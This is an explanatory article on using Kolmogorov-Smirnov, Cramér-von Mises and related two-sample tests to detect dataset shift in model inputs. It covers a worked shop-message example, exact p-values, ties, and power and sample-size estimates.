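# Two-sample tests for detecting dataset shift in streams of model inputs

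## Comparing a stream of inputs with a reference sample

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two collections of measurements could have come from the same source. Engineers who run machine-learning models use these tests to look for dataset shift, a difference between the data used to build and check a model and the data it now receives. Software documentation usually calls this drift.

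Teams compare incoming inputs with a reference sample because a model returns an answer for any input, even when its accuracy has fallen. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained an image classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, using only the scene types found in both. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. A team running that classifier in the field would not have known about the drop, because new photographs arrive without correct labels. The team could still compare the new photographs with the training photographs.

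### From stored messages to an alarm

Suppose an online shop uses a classifier to sort about 3,000 customer messages a day into categories such as refunds, late deliveries and account problems. In March, the shop's staff labelled 10,000 messages by hand and found that the classifier had sorted them well. The shop kept these messages as its reference sample, the stored inputs that represent normal conditions. Every evening, a program tests that day's messages, called the current window, against the reference sample.

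Raw text is awkward to compare statistically, so the program compares vectors that the classifier computes from the messages before choosing a category. Each vector, called a latent representation or embedding, is a list of perhaps 768 numbers, and messages with similar content tend to get similar vectors. The same version of the model has to compute the vectors for both samples. Otherwise, a difference between the samples might come from the model rather than the messages. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) studied this approach with images. They reduced old and new inputs to a shorter representation and ran a two-sample test on the result.

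A distribution gives the probability of each possible input value. Nobody knows the distribution of the shop's messages. The shop has only samples, and two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly. If 5% of messages are about late deliveries in the long run, a day of 3,000 messages will include 150 of them on average, but 140 or 162 would be unremarkable because the count typically varies by about 12 in either direction by chance.

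The null hypothesis is that the March messages and today's messages come from the same distribution. The test reduces the difference between the two samples to one number, the test statistic. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, this is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. To estimate how often chance alone would produce a number that large, the program can pool all 13,000 messages, split them at random into groups of 10,000 and 3,000, and compute the statistic for the two groups. It repeats this a thousand times. If eight of the thousand random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.008. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that nothing has changed, which the test does not give.

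Before testing, the team picks a significance level, commonly 0.05, and the program raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below it. The significance level is the probability that a single test raises a false alarm, which is an alarm when nothing has changed. At 0.05, a shop that tests every evening should expect about 18 false alarms in a year with no shift. Power is the probability of an alarm when there is a shift. If the test would raise an alarm on 80 out of 100 days when delivery complaints have doubled, its power against that shift is 0.8. Power depends on the size and kind of shift and on the number of inputs, and it falls when the team lowers the significance level to get fewer false alarms.

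### Many ordinary messages and one strange one

Suppose a courier company goes on strike and messages about late deliveries rise from 150 a day to 450. The increase is about 25 times the usual daily fluctuation, so a two-sample test will raise an alarm if it uses a number that separates delivery messages from the rest. A program that inspected the messages one at a time would miss the change, because each message is ordinary and the reference sample contains about 500 like it.

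If a day's 3,000 messages resemble those from March except that one is a page of chess notation, that page can change the fraction of messages with any given property by at most 1 in 3,000, or 0.03 percentage points. Chance alone moves the share of delivery messages by about 0.4 points. Tests that compare such fractions, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises tests, therefore cannot detect the chess page, however unusual it is.

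Checking a single input against the reference sample is called outlier detection, or out-of-distribution detection when the input is to a model. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a hypothesis test, on a sample of one, of whether the input could have come from the reference distribution. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) compares this test with the window-based one and judges the single-input test suitable for detecting anomalies but poorly suited to detecting distribution shift. Conversely, Rabanser and colleagues point out that their method cannot decide whether any particular input is normal.

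A shift may affect only some of the inputs in a batch. Rabanser and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or all of the images in a batch and recorded how often their best method detected the shift. With 50 images, it detected the shift in 24% of cases when a tenth of the batch was affected and in 52% when half was. They suggest that outlier detection might work better for the 10% case. But with 1,000 images, the detection rate for that case rose to 54%, so the low rate was partly due to the small number of images.

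Almansour and Tonguz tried both approaches on the aerial photographs. Methods that scored one photograph at a time separated old from new only moderately, scoring between 0.71 and 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A Cramér-von Mises test on windows of just 16 photographs detected the shift consistently. The two results use different measures, so they can't be ranked directly, but they are consistent with the fact that a shift too slight to judge from one photograph adds up over a window.

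A short-lived change can still be a shift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes an outlier, a single anomalous example, from a blip, a short run of examples that all come from one temporarily different distribution. The paper's example of a blip is an online shop's sales data on Cyber Monday.

### Inputs, labels and the link between them

If X is an input and Y is its correct label, any of three distributions can change: P(X), the distribution of inputs; P(Y), the distribution of labels; and P(Y|X), the distribution of labels for a given input. P(Y|X) is the rule that connects a message with its correct category.

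The strike changes P(X) because it changes the mix of messages. Suppose instead that in June the shop opens a replacements desk to handle messages about damaged goods, which used to belong under refunds. Customers write exactly as before, but the classifier is now wrong about every such message. No test on the messages can reveal this, because their distribution is the same as in March. This is a change in P(Y|X). Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) write in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that monitors can detect changes in P(X) without labels, but typically need labels to detect changes in P(Y|X). Changes in P(X) are usually called virtual drift, and changes in P(Y|X) real drift. The name "virtual" is misleading, because a strike that triples the kind of message on which the classifier does worst will lower its accuracy without changing the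 right answer to any message.

Changes in P(Y) usually leave a trace in the inputs. The distribution of messages is a weighted sum over the categories,

$$P(X) = \sum_y P(Y=y)\,P(X \mid Y=y),$$

and if each category keeps its typical wording while the weights change, the sum generally changes as well. It need not, as an example from Webb and colleagues shows. A factory makes products a and b in equal numbers, and 10% of each are defective. Engineers improve product a and halve its defect rate. The overall share of defective items falls from 10% to 7.5%, so P(Y) has changed along with P(Y|X), but the inputs are still half a and half b. If the product type is all that the monitor receives, there is nothing for it to detect.

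When correct labels arrive, a team can run a two-sample test on the model's errors instead of its inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists this as the standard approach to changes in P(Y|X). Labels often arrive late or never, which explains much of what engineers monitor in practice.

### Current use

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources on monitoring deployed systems, 37 of them academic and the rest mostly tool websites and preprints. A change in P(X), which they call feature drift, was among the properties these sources monitored most often. Only two sources monitored changes in P(Y|X). The reference sample in such systems is either the training data or a snapshot of recent production data. Software generally runs the comparison and sends alerts automatically, while people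 choose what to measure, help set the thresholds and investigate the alerts.

The sources describe formal two-sample tests less often than distances between distributions, fixed rules or simple thresholds on a metric. Comparisons of embeddings get less attention than any of these. For systems that generate text, many sources use a second language model to grade the output.

How well these methods work is largely unknown. Naveed and colleagues found that, of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled evaluation, and nine report an evaluation in live production. The popularity of input monitoring is therefore weak evidence that it is useful. Nine sources also report that it is hard to tell a real shift from seasonal variation and noise. How hard this is depends on how the shift unfolds over time.

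### Sudden, gradual and recurring shifts

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) state in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that a stream contains a shift if and only if an input and its arrival time are statistically dependent, meaning that the input provides some information about when it arrived.

In a sudden shift, the distribution changes between one input and the next. For example, if the courier's strike begins at noon, the messages after noon come from a different distribution. A window that spans the change contains inputs from both distributions. If half of the day's messages arrive before noon, and the share about deliveries rises from 5% before noon to 15% after, the share for the whole day is 10%.

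A gradual shift takes time, and it has two forms. In the mixing form, inputs from a new distribution make up a growing share of the stream. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) writes this as

$$P_t = (1-s(t))\,P_A + s(t)\,P_B, \qquad s(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(t-t_0)/w}},$$

where $P_A$ is the old distribution, $P_B$ the new one, $t_0$ the midpoint and $w$ the duration. Say the shop expands into a second country, where customers write differently, and eventually serves only that country, with a duration of 20 days. Twenty days before the midpoint, 1.8% of messages come from the new customers, about 54 a day. Ten days before it the share is 12%, and at the midpoint it is half. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, remarks that the first arrivals from a new source are easy to mistake for random noise.

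In the moving form, the whole distribution shifts gradually, with no second source, as when customers' messages grow half a word longer each day. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that consecutive stages of this change may be indistinguishable, even though the last stage is far from the first.

A mixing shift and a moving shift can start and end with the same distributions but differ sharply in between. If typical message length goes from 40 words to 70, then halfway through a mixing shift, half of the messages have around 40 words and half around 70. Halfway through a moving shift, most have around 55. The average is 55 in both cases, so a monitor that tracked only averages could not distinguish the two shifts, even though the full distributions are very different.

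Researchers name these two forms of drift inconsistently. Žliobaitė observed that researchers used "gradual" for both, and proposed keeping it for mixing and calling the moving form "incremental". Cerqueira and colleagues follow that usage. Webb and colleagues call mixing "probabilistic", and apply "gradual" to any change in small steps and "incremental" to any steady progression from old to new, so a single shift can be all three. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) uses "incremental" and "gradual" interchangeably. Anyone who reads that a detector handles gradual drift has to check the simulated data to learn which form the experimenters meant.

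A recurring shift brings back an earlier distribution, as when weekend messages differ from weekday ones every week. Žliobaitė does not count seasonality as drift when its timing is known in advance, but a two-sample test can still flag it. If the shop's staff collected the reference sample only on weekdays, a sufficiently powerful test will raise an alarm every Saturday. Using a separate reference sample for weekends fixes this.

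### The assumption of independent inputs

The usual tests assume that, between shifts, the inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn from the same distribution and is unaffected by earlier draws. *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) gives this as a standard assumption of stream learning. The shuffling procedure also depends on it, because dealing messages into random piles makes sense only if any message could just as well have landed in either pile.

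Inputs in real streams are often not independent. In an extreme case, each customer with a problem sends ten messages about it on the same day. The 3,000 messages then come from 300 people and carry roughly as much information as 300 independent messages. The number of delivery messages still averages 150, but it typically varies by about 38 instead of 12. A day with 200 of them is within the usual range, but a test that assumes independence would treat it as a deviation of more than four times the normal fluctuation and raise a false alarm. Keeping one message per customer per day would fix this case, but it wouldn't help when a storm delays a lorry and hundreds of different customers write about it. Rabanser and colleagues left streams with strongly correlated neighbouring inputs for future work.

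## How the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises tests work

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) and Cramér-von Mises (CvM) tests compare two samples of single numbers. An embedding contains hundreds of numbers, so a monitor has to reduce each input to one number or test each coordinate separately. Suppose for now that the shop's program keeps one number per message, such as one coordinate of the message's embedding.

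### Two ways to measure the gap

The empirical distribution function of a sample gives, for each value x, the fraction of the sample that is at or below x. If 6,200 of the 10,000 March messages have a value of 0.5 or less, the function equals 0.62 at 0.5. Its graph is a staircase that starts at 0, rises by 1/10,000 at each message's value and ends at 1. Unlike a histogram, the function doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of bins, an advantage that Whelan (2018) points out in *Statistics of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Type*.

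Let F be the empirical distribution function of the reference sample, which has n values, and G that of the current window, which has m. The KS distance is the largest vertical gap between the two staircases:

$$D = \sup_x |F(x) - G(x)|.$$

Sup stands for supremum, which here is the maximum. Both empirical distribution functions change only at data points, so the program has to check only those n + m points.

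The CvM statistic uses the gaps at all the data points. If $z_1, \dots, z_{n+m}$ are the values of both samples pooled together, then

$$T = \frac{nm}{(n+m)^2} \sum_{k=1}^{n+m} \bigl(F(z_k) - G(z_k)\bigr)^2.$$

The factor in front keeps T on the same scale for any sample sizes. Under the null hypothesis, the average of T is 1/6 + 1/(6(n+m)), or about 0.167 for large samples. *A rank-based Cramér–von-Mises-type test for two samples* (Curry, Dang and Sang, 2019) derives this formula for a closely related statistic with the same average. D has no such factor, and under the null hypothesis it shrinks towards zero as the samples grow.

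Both statistics began as ways to compare one sample with a known distribution. Harald Cramér in 1928 and Richard von Mises in 1931 introduced the version with squared gaps, according to *A C++ Program for the Cramér-von Mises Two-Sample Test* (Xiao, Gordon and Yakovlev, 2007). Andrey Kolmogorov studied the largest gap in *On The Empirical Determination of A Distribution Law*, published in Italian in 1933. *Computing the Cumulative Distribution Function and Quantiles of the limit* (2018) recounts that he wanted to know how close an empirical distribution function comes to the true one, and that other authors only later used his result to test whether a sample fits a distribution. Nikolai Smirnov extended the method to two samples later in the 1930s and published a table of the large-sample probabilities as *Table for Estimating the Goodness of Fit of Empirical Distributions* (1948).

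The usual citation for the two-sample CvM test is Anderson (1962), *On the Distribution of the Two-Sample Cramer-von Mises Criterion*. Anderson worked out the statistic's distribution for small samples and supplied the tables needed to use the test. Curry and colleagues list studies of the statistic from 1951 onwards, so Anderson did not invent it.

### A worked example

Take a reference sample of five values, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, and a current window of five, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0. In order, the pooled values are:

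| Value | Sample | F | G | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | reference | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | reference | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | reference | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | new | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | reference | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.1 | new | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 | reference | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.3 | new | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
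| 1.6 | new | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2.0 | new | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.6, so D = 0.6. The squared gaps add up to 1.80, and multiplying that by 25/100 gives T = 0.45.

Anderson also wrote T in terms of ranks, meaning positions in the pooled, sorted list. If $r_i$ is the rank of the i-th smallest reference value and $s_j$ the rank of the j-th smallest new value, then

$$T = \frac{nR + mS}{nm(n+m)} - \frac{4nm-1}{6(n+m)}, \qquad R = \sum_i (r_i - i)^2, \quad S = \sum_j (s_j - j)^2.$$

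The difference $r_i - i$ is the number of new values below the i-th reference value, and $s_j - j$ is the number of reference values below the j-th new value. In the example, the reference values have ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, with differences 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The new values have ranks 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, with differences 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The squared differences add up to R = 5 for the reference values and S = 100 for the new values, so nR + mS = 5 × 5 + 5 × 100 = 525. Then T = 525/250 − 99/60 = 2.10 − 1.65 = 0.45, as before.

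### Why only the order matters

If the largest new value were 200 instead of 2.0, the gaps in the table would be the same, and so would D and T. Taking the logarithm of every value, or applying any other transformation that keeps the values in order, would also leave D and T unchanged. This is why the CvM statistic adds up gaps at data points instead of measuring the area between the staircases. Whelan notes that cubing all the data would change the area but not the question being tested.

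The null distributions of D and T follow from this. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the ten values are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and all 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders of the draws are equally likely. D and T depend only on which five places in the sorted list belong to the reference sample. There are 252 ways to choose those places. Each covers 5! × 5! = 14,400 of the orders, so each has probability 1/252.

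Statisticians call the two tests distribution-free because this argument holds for a continuous distribution of any shape. The same table of p-values therefore works for message lengths, embedding coordinates or any other continuous quantity. The argument does require independent draws, so it fails when, for example, one customer sends ten messages about the same problem.

The exact p-value is the fraction of the 252 arrangements whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. To count them for D, we can treat the sorted list as a walk that steps up for each reference value and down for each new one. The walk starts and ends at zero, and its height at each point is five times the gap, so D is at least 0.6 exactly when the walk reaches +3 or −3. If a walk reaches +3, swapping its up and down steps after it first gets there produces a walk that ends at +6, with eight steps up and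 two down. Each walk ending at +6 comes from exactly one original walk, and there are 45 of them, so 45 of the original walks reach +3. By symmetry, another 45 reach −3. No walk can reach both heights and return to zero in ten steps, so 90 of the 252 arrangements have D of at least 0.6, and p = 0.357.

For T, the count uses the sum of the squared heights, which is 45 in the example. Of the 252 walks, 22 have a sum of at least 45, so p = 22/252 = 0.087.

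### Why the two tests disagree

Neither test raises an alarm at a significance level of 0.05, but the CvM test comes fairly close, while the KS result is unremarkable. The KS distance depends only on the largest gap between F and G, and with five values in each sample, a gap of 0.6 often arises by chance. Gaps that last over many points are less common. In the example, F is above G at nine of the ten points, and by at least 0.4 at seven in a row.

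In another arrangement, three reference values come first, then three new ones, and the rest alternate, starting with a reference value. The largest gap is again 0.6, so the KS p-value is again 0.357. But the gap closes quickly, so T is only 0.21, not far above its average of 0.183 for samples of this size.

The tests also disagree partly because D can take so few values. With five values in each sample, D is always a multiple of 0.2, and its p-value falls from 0.357 at 0.6 to 0.079 at 0.8 and 0.008 at 1. Raising a single new value from 0.8 to 0.95 moves it past the reference value at 0.9. D becomes 0.8 and T becomes 0.57, with exact p-values of 0.079 and 0.032, and this small change is enough for the CvM test to raise an alarm. The steps in D shrink as samples grow, but D still depends only on the largest gap between the empirical distribution functions, while T sums the squared gaps. This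 difference largely determines which test is stronger against a given change.

### Computing p-values for real samples

With 10,000 reference messages and 3,000 new ones, no program could list every arrangement, so the shop's nightly test samples them by random shuffling. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) describes one refinement, which is to count the real statistic among the shuffled ones. If eight of 1,000 shuffled statistics match or exceed the real one, the p-value is 9/1,001, or 0.009. Without the extra count, a program could report a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

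With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. That is too coarse for a team that tests all 768 coordinates of an embedding and divides its error probability of 0.05 among them, because each test then needs a p-value below 0.000065. For the KS test, a program can instead count arrangements exactly without listing them. After i reference values and j new ones, the gap is |i/n − j/m|. Let $A_{i,j}$ be the number of ways to reach that point with the gap below d all along. Then

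$$A_{i,j} = A_{i-1,j} + A_{i,j-1},$$

with $A_{i,j} = 0$ wherever the gap is d or more. The p-value is one minus the fraction of all arrangements that survive to the end. In the worked example 162 of 252 survive.

Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values*, pointed out that this method gives a wrong answer when the p-value is tiny. The fraction of arrangements that stay within the gap is then so close to one that the computer rounds it before subtracting. Viehmann's version avoids the subtraction by tracking the fraction of arrangements that have already exceeded the gap.

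Xiao and colleagues give a similar recursion for the CvM test. In their example, which compares 12,558 genes in two groups of 43 patients, a gene with T = 2.225 had an exact p-value of 0.0000021, while the large-sample approximation gave 0.0000040. Multiplied by the number of genes, these become 0.027 and 0.050, so the gene is clearly significant with the exact p-value but narrowly misses significance with the approximation. Per-coordinate tests on embeddings also rely on the far tail of the distribution.

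### Thresholds for large samples

For a single test on thousands of inputs, a simple formula is usually enough. Smirnov showed that, as both samples grow, the probability under the null hypothesis that $D\sqrt{nm/(n+m)}$ is at least x approaches

$$2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{k-1} e^{-2k^2x^2}.$$

At a significance level of 0.05, the terms after the first contribute less than one part in a million. Setting the first term, $2e^{-2x^2}$, equal to a significance level a and solving for x gives the usual rule, which is to raise an alarm if

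$$D > c(a)\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}, \qquad c(a) = \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{a}{2}}.$$

The constant c(a) is 1.358 at the 0.05 level, 1.628 at 0.01 and 1.949 at 0.001. For the shop, the square root is 0.0208, so the threshold at the 0.05 level is 0.028. If 62% of the March messages have a value of 0.5 or less, the test will raise an alarm on an evening when only 59% do.

For two samples of five, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's threshold at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% is 0.859. The statistic D exceeds this threshold only when it equals 1, meaning that every value in one sample lies below every value in the other. Under the null hypothesis, this happens with probability 0.008, so the actual false-alarm rate is below 1%.

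The CvM test needs no such formula because T is already on a fixed scale. Its 5% critical value for large samples is about 0.461, whatever the values of n and m. In the worked example, T is 0.45, just below this threshold. The large-sample approximation gives a p-value of about 0.054, while the exact p-value is 0.087.

The accuracy of these approximations depends on the sample sizes. Viehmann reports that J. L. Hodges studied the KS approximation in the 1950s for samples of 12 to 18 values and judged it "highly inaccurate". *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) also warns that the KS approximation can be poor for finite samples and recommends the permutation test, whose error rate is exact. Anderson found the CvM approximation more accurate than the KS one at moderate sample sizes. In *Small-Sample Distributions of the Two-sample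 Cramer-Von Mises' $W^2$*, Burr (1964) checked the CvM approximation for every pair of samples with at least four values each and at most 17 in total. For p-values between 0.01 and 0.1, it was within about 35% of the true value except when both samples had five values, as in the worked example.

By default, the Python library SciPy computes exact Cramér-von Mises p-values when neither sample has more than 20 values and uses the asymptotic approximation otherwise. The approximation's error is negligible for a monitor with windows of thousands of inputs and a significance level near 0.05.

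### Ties and discrete values

The description so far assumes that no two values are equal. Embeddings can contain equal values because many networks replace negative values with exactly zero, teams round the numbers to save storage, and two customers who send the same one-line message get the same vector.

When values in the two samples are tied, F and G both jump at that point, and the program can compare them only after the jump. Breaking the ties at random would add comparisons that could increase the largest gap but never reduce it. A KS test that ignores ties is therefore conservative, meaning that its false-alarm rate is below the stated level, and it misses more shifts as a result.

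The loss can be severe if the program records only whether a message is about a late delivery. D is then the difference between two proportions. If half of all messages were about late deliveries, the threshold of 0.028 would produce false alarms in 0.7% of tests instead of 5%. If only 5% were, the false-alarm rate would be about one in two billion. A rise from 5% to 7%, or from 150 such messages a day to 210, would not raise an alarm because the gap of 0.02 is below the threshold. Yet fewer than one in 10,000 random splits of the pooled messages would give a gap that large.

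The CvM statistic needs a convention for ties. SciPy gives tied values the average of the ranks they occupy, while SAS's *The NPAR1WAY Procedure* counts the squared gap at each distinct value once for every observation there. According to SciPy's documentation, the p-value is "likely to be conservative" for discrete data, but it can also be too low. Suppose the ten values in the worked example are recorded only as below or above 1. Four reference values and one new value are below 1, so D is still 0.6, and T is still 0.45 under either convention. With only two possible values, there is only one gap, so the two tests are equivalent. Shuffling gives a gap of 0.6 or more in 52 of 252 splits, so the correct p-value for both tests is 0.206. The tables for continuous data would give 0.357 for the KS test, too high, and 0.087 for the CvM test, too low.

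Shuffling handles ties correctly because each shuffled dataset contains the same ties as the real one. *Efficient exact calculation of p-values* (Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev, 2026) extends the exact KS recursion to tied data by checking the gap only where a group of equal values ends. The accompanying software gives at least 14 correct digits for pooled samples of up to 100,000 values, which is more than enough for the shop. *Cramér-von Mises statistics for discrete distributions* (Choulakian, Lockhart and Stephens) provides separate statistics and tables for comparing one sample with a known discrete distribution.

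When categories have no natural order, D depends on how they are listed, because the cumulative curves do. Suppose two of four message categories each gain 10 percentage points and the other two each lose 10. D is 0.2 if the growing categories are listed first, but 0.1 if growing and shrinking categories alternate. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, applied a KS distance to the shares of vehicles making eight kinds of movement at a road junction. Their formula for traffic data takes the largest difference between shares rather than between cumulative curves. This measure doesn't depend on order, but it is no longer the KS distance, and the thresholds above don't apply to it. They used it to measure shift rather than as a test, partly because the standard significance results are for continuous data.

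### Giving more weight to the tails

Both tests give little weight to the extremes of a distribution. Near either end of the data, F and G are both close to 0 or both close to 1, so the gap between them can't be large. The gap also varies less by chance there. For the shop's samples, it typically varies by about 0.010 at the median and by about 0.002 at the point below which 1% of values lie. A gap of 0.01 is unremarkable at the median and nearly five times the usual variation at the 1% point, but it counts equally in D and T at both points.

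The Anderson-Darling test corrects for this by dividing each squared gap by a quantity proportional to its variance. In 1952, Anderson and Darling worked out the large-sample theory for comparing one sample with a known distribution, and A. N. Pettitt studied a two-sample version in 1976. If H is the empirical distribution function of the pooled sample, the two-sample statistic is

$$A^2 = \frac{nm}{(n+m)^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n+m-1}\frac{\bigl(F(z_k)-G(z_k)\bigr)^2}{H(z_k)\bigl(1-H(z_k)\bigr)}.$$

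The sum leaves out the last point, where the gap is always zero. A squared gap at the 1% point gets about 25 times the weight of an equal one at the median. In the worked example, A² is 2.27, and 14 of the 252 arrangements give a value at least that large, so p = 0.056. Dimitrova and colleagues describe a similarly weighted version of the KS distance, which divides each gap by the square root of H(1 − H) before taking the maximum.

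The Kuiper test changes how the gaps combine. Its statistic adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest in the other:

$$V = \sup_x\bigl(F(x)-G(x)\bigr) + \sup_x\bigl(G(x)-F(x)\bigr).$$

In the worked example F is never below G, so the second term is zero and V equals D, at 0.6. But a V of 0.6 or more is more likely to arise by chance than a D of 0.6 or more, because V counts gaps in both directions. The p-value is therefore 0.754 for V, compared with 0.357 for D. Suppose instead that two new values lie below all five reference values and the other three lie above them. The largest gaps are then 0.4 in one direction and 0.6 in the other, so D and its p-value are unchanged, but V is 1. Only 10 of the 252 arrangements give a V of 1, so the Kuiper p-value is 0.040.

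V also suits times of day and other circular data because it doesn't depend on where the circle starts. If the shop compares the hours at which customers write, starting the day at 4 a.m. instead of midnight can change D but not V. When Dimitrova and colleagues measured two samples of angles from a different axis and in the opposite direction, the Kuiper statistic stayed at 0.183 and its p-value at 0.006.

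## Which differences the tests detect, and how many inputs they need

Given enough data, the KS and CvM tests will detect any change in the distribution of a single number. Whether they detect it in one day's messages depends on the size of the change and where in the distribution it happens. The figures below are for one test on one coordinate. A monitor that tests hundreds of coordinates needs stricter thresholds, and therefore more inputs.

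### Consistency and power

A test is consistent if its power against any fixed difference approaches 1 as the samples grow. The KS test is consistent because its threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the two true distribution functions differ by some amount at a point x, the observed gap at x approaches that amount, and the threshold eventually falls below it. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proves that the power of the one-sample version approaches 1 even if the difference shrinks as the sample grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

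Consistency is a weak guarantee, because two consistent tests can perform very differently on samples of ordinary size (Dowd, 2020, *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic*). The shop gets 3,000 messages a day, so it needs to know each test's power at that sample size.

### A rough guide to sample size

Let δ be the true KS distance, meaning the largest gap between the two true distribution functions rather than between the samples. With n inputs in each sample, the threshold at the 0.05 level is 1.358√(2/n). Setting this equal to δ gives

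$$n = \frac{2 \times 1.358^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{3.7}{\delta^2}.$$

The table applies this to four changes, assuming a normal distribution in every row except the second. The last column gives the window size the shop would need with its 10,000 reference messages.

| Change | True distance | Inputs per sample | Window, with 10,000 reference inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.040 | 2,300 | 1,300 |
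| 10% of inputs lie above the entire old range | 0.100 | 370 | 190 |
| 10% of inputs come from a source whose mean is one standard deviation higher | 0.038 | 2,500 | 1,400 |
| The standard deviation grows 1.5-fold | 0.097 | 390 | 200 |

A large reference sample can cut the necessary window by at most about half, because the window's random variation remains. Random variation in the reference sample also sets a limit, so with 10,000 reference messages, the threshold stays above 0.0136 however many new messages the shop collects.

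These figures are rough. At the point where the true gap is widest, the observed gap is about equally likely to be above or below δ, so these sample sizes give at least about 50% power. Allowing for random variation at that point, to be sure of at least 80% power, raises the number of inputs needed per sample to about 6.3/δ², or 4,000 for the first row.

The true power is often higher, because D is the largest of many gaps and chance can push any of them over the threshold. *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Tests* (Linden, 2026), which is about checking whether treatment groups in medical studies are comparable, includes simulations of a 0.1 standard deviation shift in normal data. The largest runs had groups of 1,600 and 2,400, with random weights that reduced the effective sample size by 40%. This made them about as informative as two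 unweighted samples of 1,150 each, half the size given by the guide. The KS test still detected the shift in 54% of 2,000 runs.

The shop's samples can reveal a shift of 0.05 standard deviations about as reliably as Linden's could reveal a shift of 0.1. The program would therefore raise an alarm on about half of all evenings, even though the true distance of 0.020 is below the program's threshold of 0.028.

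### When only some of the inputs are new

Suppose a fraction e of the window comes from a new source with distribution function N, and the rest still follows the reference distribution F. The window's distribution function is then (1 − e)F + eN, and its gap from the reference is

$$F - \bigl[(1-e)F + eN\bigr] = e\,(F - N).$$

The true KS distance is therefore e times the distance between the old and new sources, and the required sample size grows as 1/e². The required sample size grows at approximately the same rate for the CvM test, whose statistic adds up squared gaps.

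If messages from customers in a second country have values one standard deviation higher on average, the guide gives a size of 25 inputs per sample when every message comes from that country, 2,500 when a tenth do, and 250,000 when one in a hundred does. This is why the early stages of a mixing shift are hard to detect, whatever window the team chooses.

The KS test cannot detect a shift that affects a small enough fraction of the inputs, even if the new inputs are extreme. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (2020) analyses a window in which a fraction of the values have moved. As the sample size n grows, the KS test becomes powerless if √n times this fraction times the KS distance that would result if every value had moved tends to zero. Since no KS distance exceeds 1, this happens whenever the fraction shrinks faster than 1/√n.

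For example, suppose 30 of the shop's 3,000 messages today have higher values than all the other 12,970. The true distance is only 0.01, while chance alone produces an average D of about 0.018, so the test will probably not detect the difference. Yet the probability that the 30 highest values would all come from today's messages by chance is less than one in 10¹⁹.

### Shifts of location and changes of spread

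When a whole distribution moves up, F is above G everywhere, which favours the CvM test because it uses all the gaps between F and G. In Linden's largest runs, the CvM test detected the shift of 0.1 standard deviations 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the KS test and 65% for the Anderson-Darling test. Dowd compared samples of 50 and found that the KS and Kuiper tests detected shifts less often than the other tests, which nearly matched the t-test, the optimal test for a shift in normal data.

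Both tests are much worse at detecting a change in spread. If values scatter more widely around the same centre, the two distribution functions cross in the middle, so the gap between them is close to zero where both tests are most sensitive. For normal data, the F-test, which compares variances directly, has an even chance of detecting a 1.5-fold increase in the standard deviation with about 25 inputs per sample, whereas the guide gives 390 for the KS test. For the shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the corresponding numbers are 770 for the t-test and 2,300 for the KS test. The guide overstates how many inputs the KS test needs, but not by enough to explain the sixteenfold difference for the change in spread.

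Curry and colleagues recommend neither the KS test nor their own CvM-type test for detecting changes in spread. In Dowd's simulations of such changes, the F-test was by far the most powerful, followed by a statistic that Dowd proposes. This statistic measures the area between the two samples' empirical distribution functions, with extra weight in the tails.

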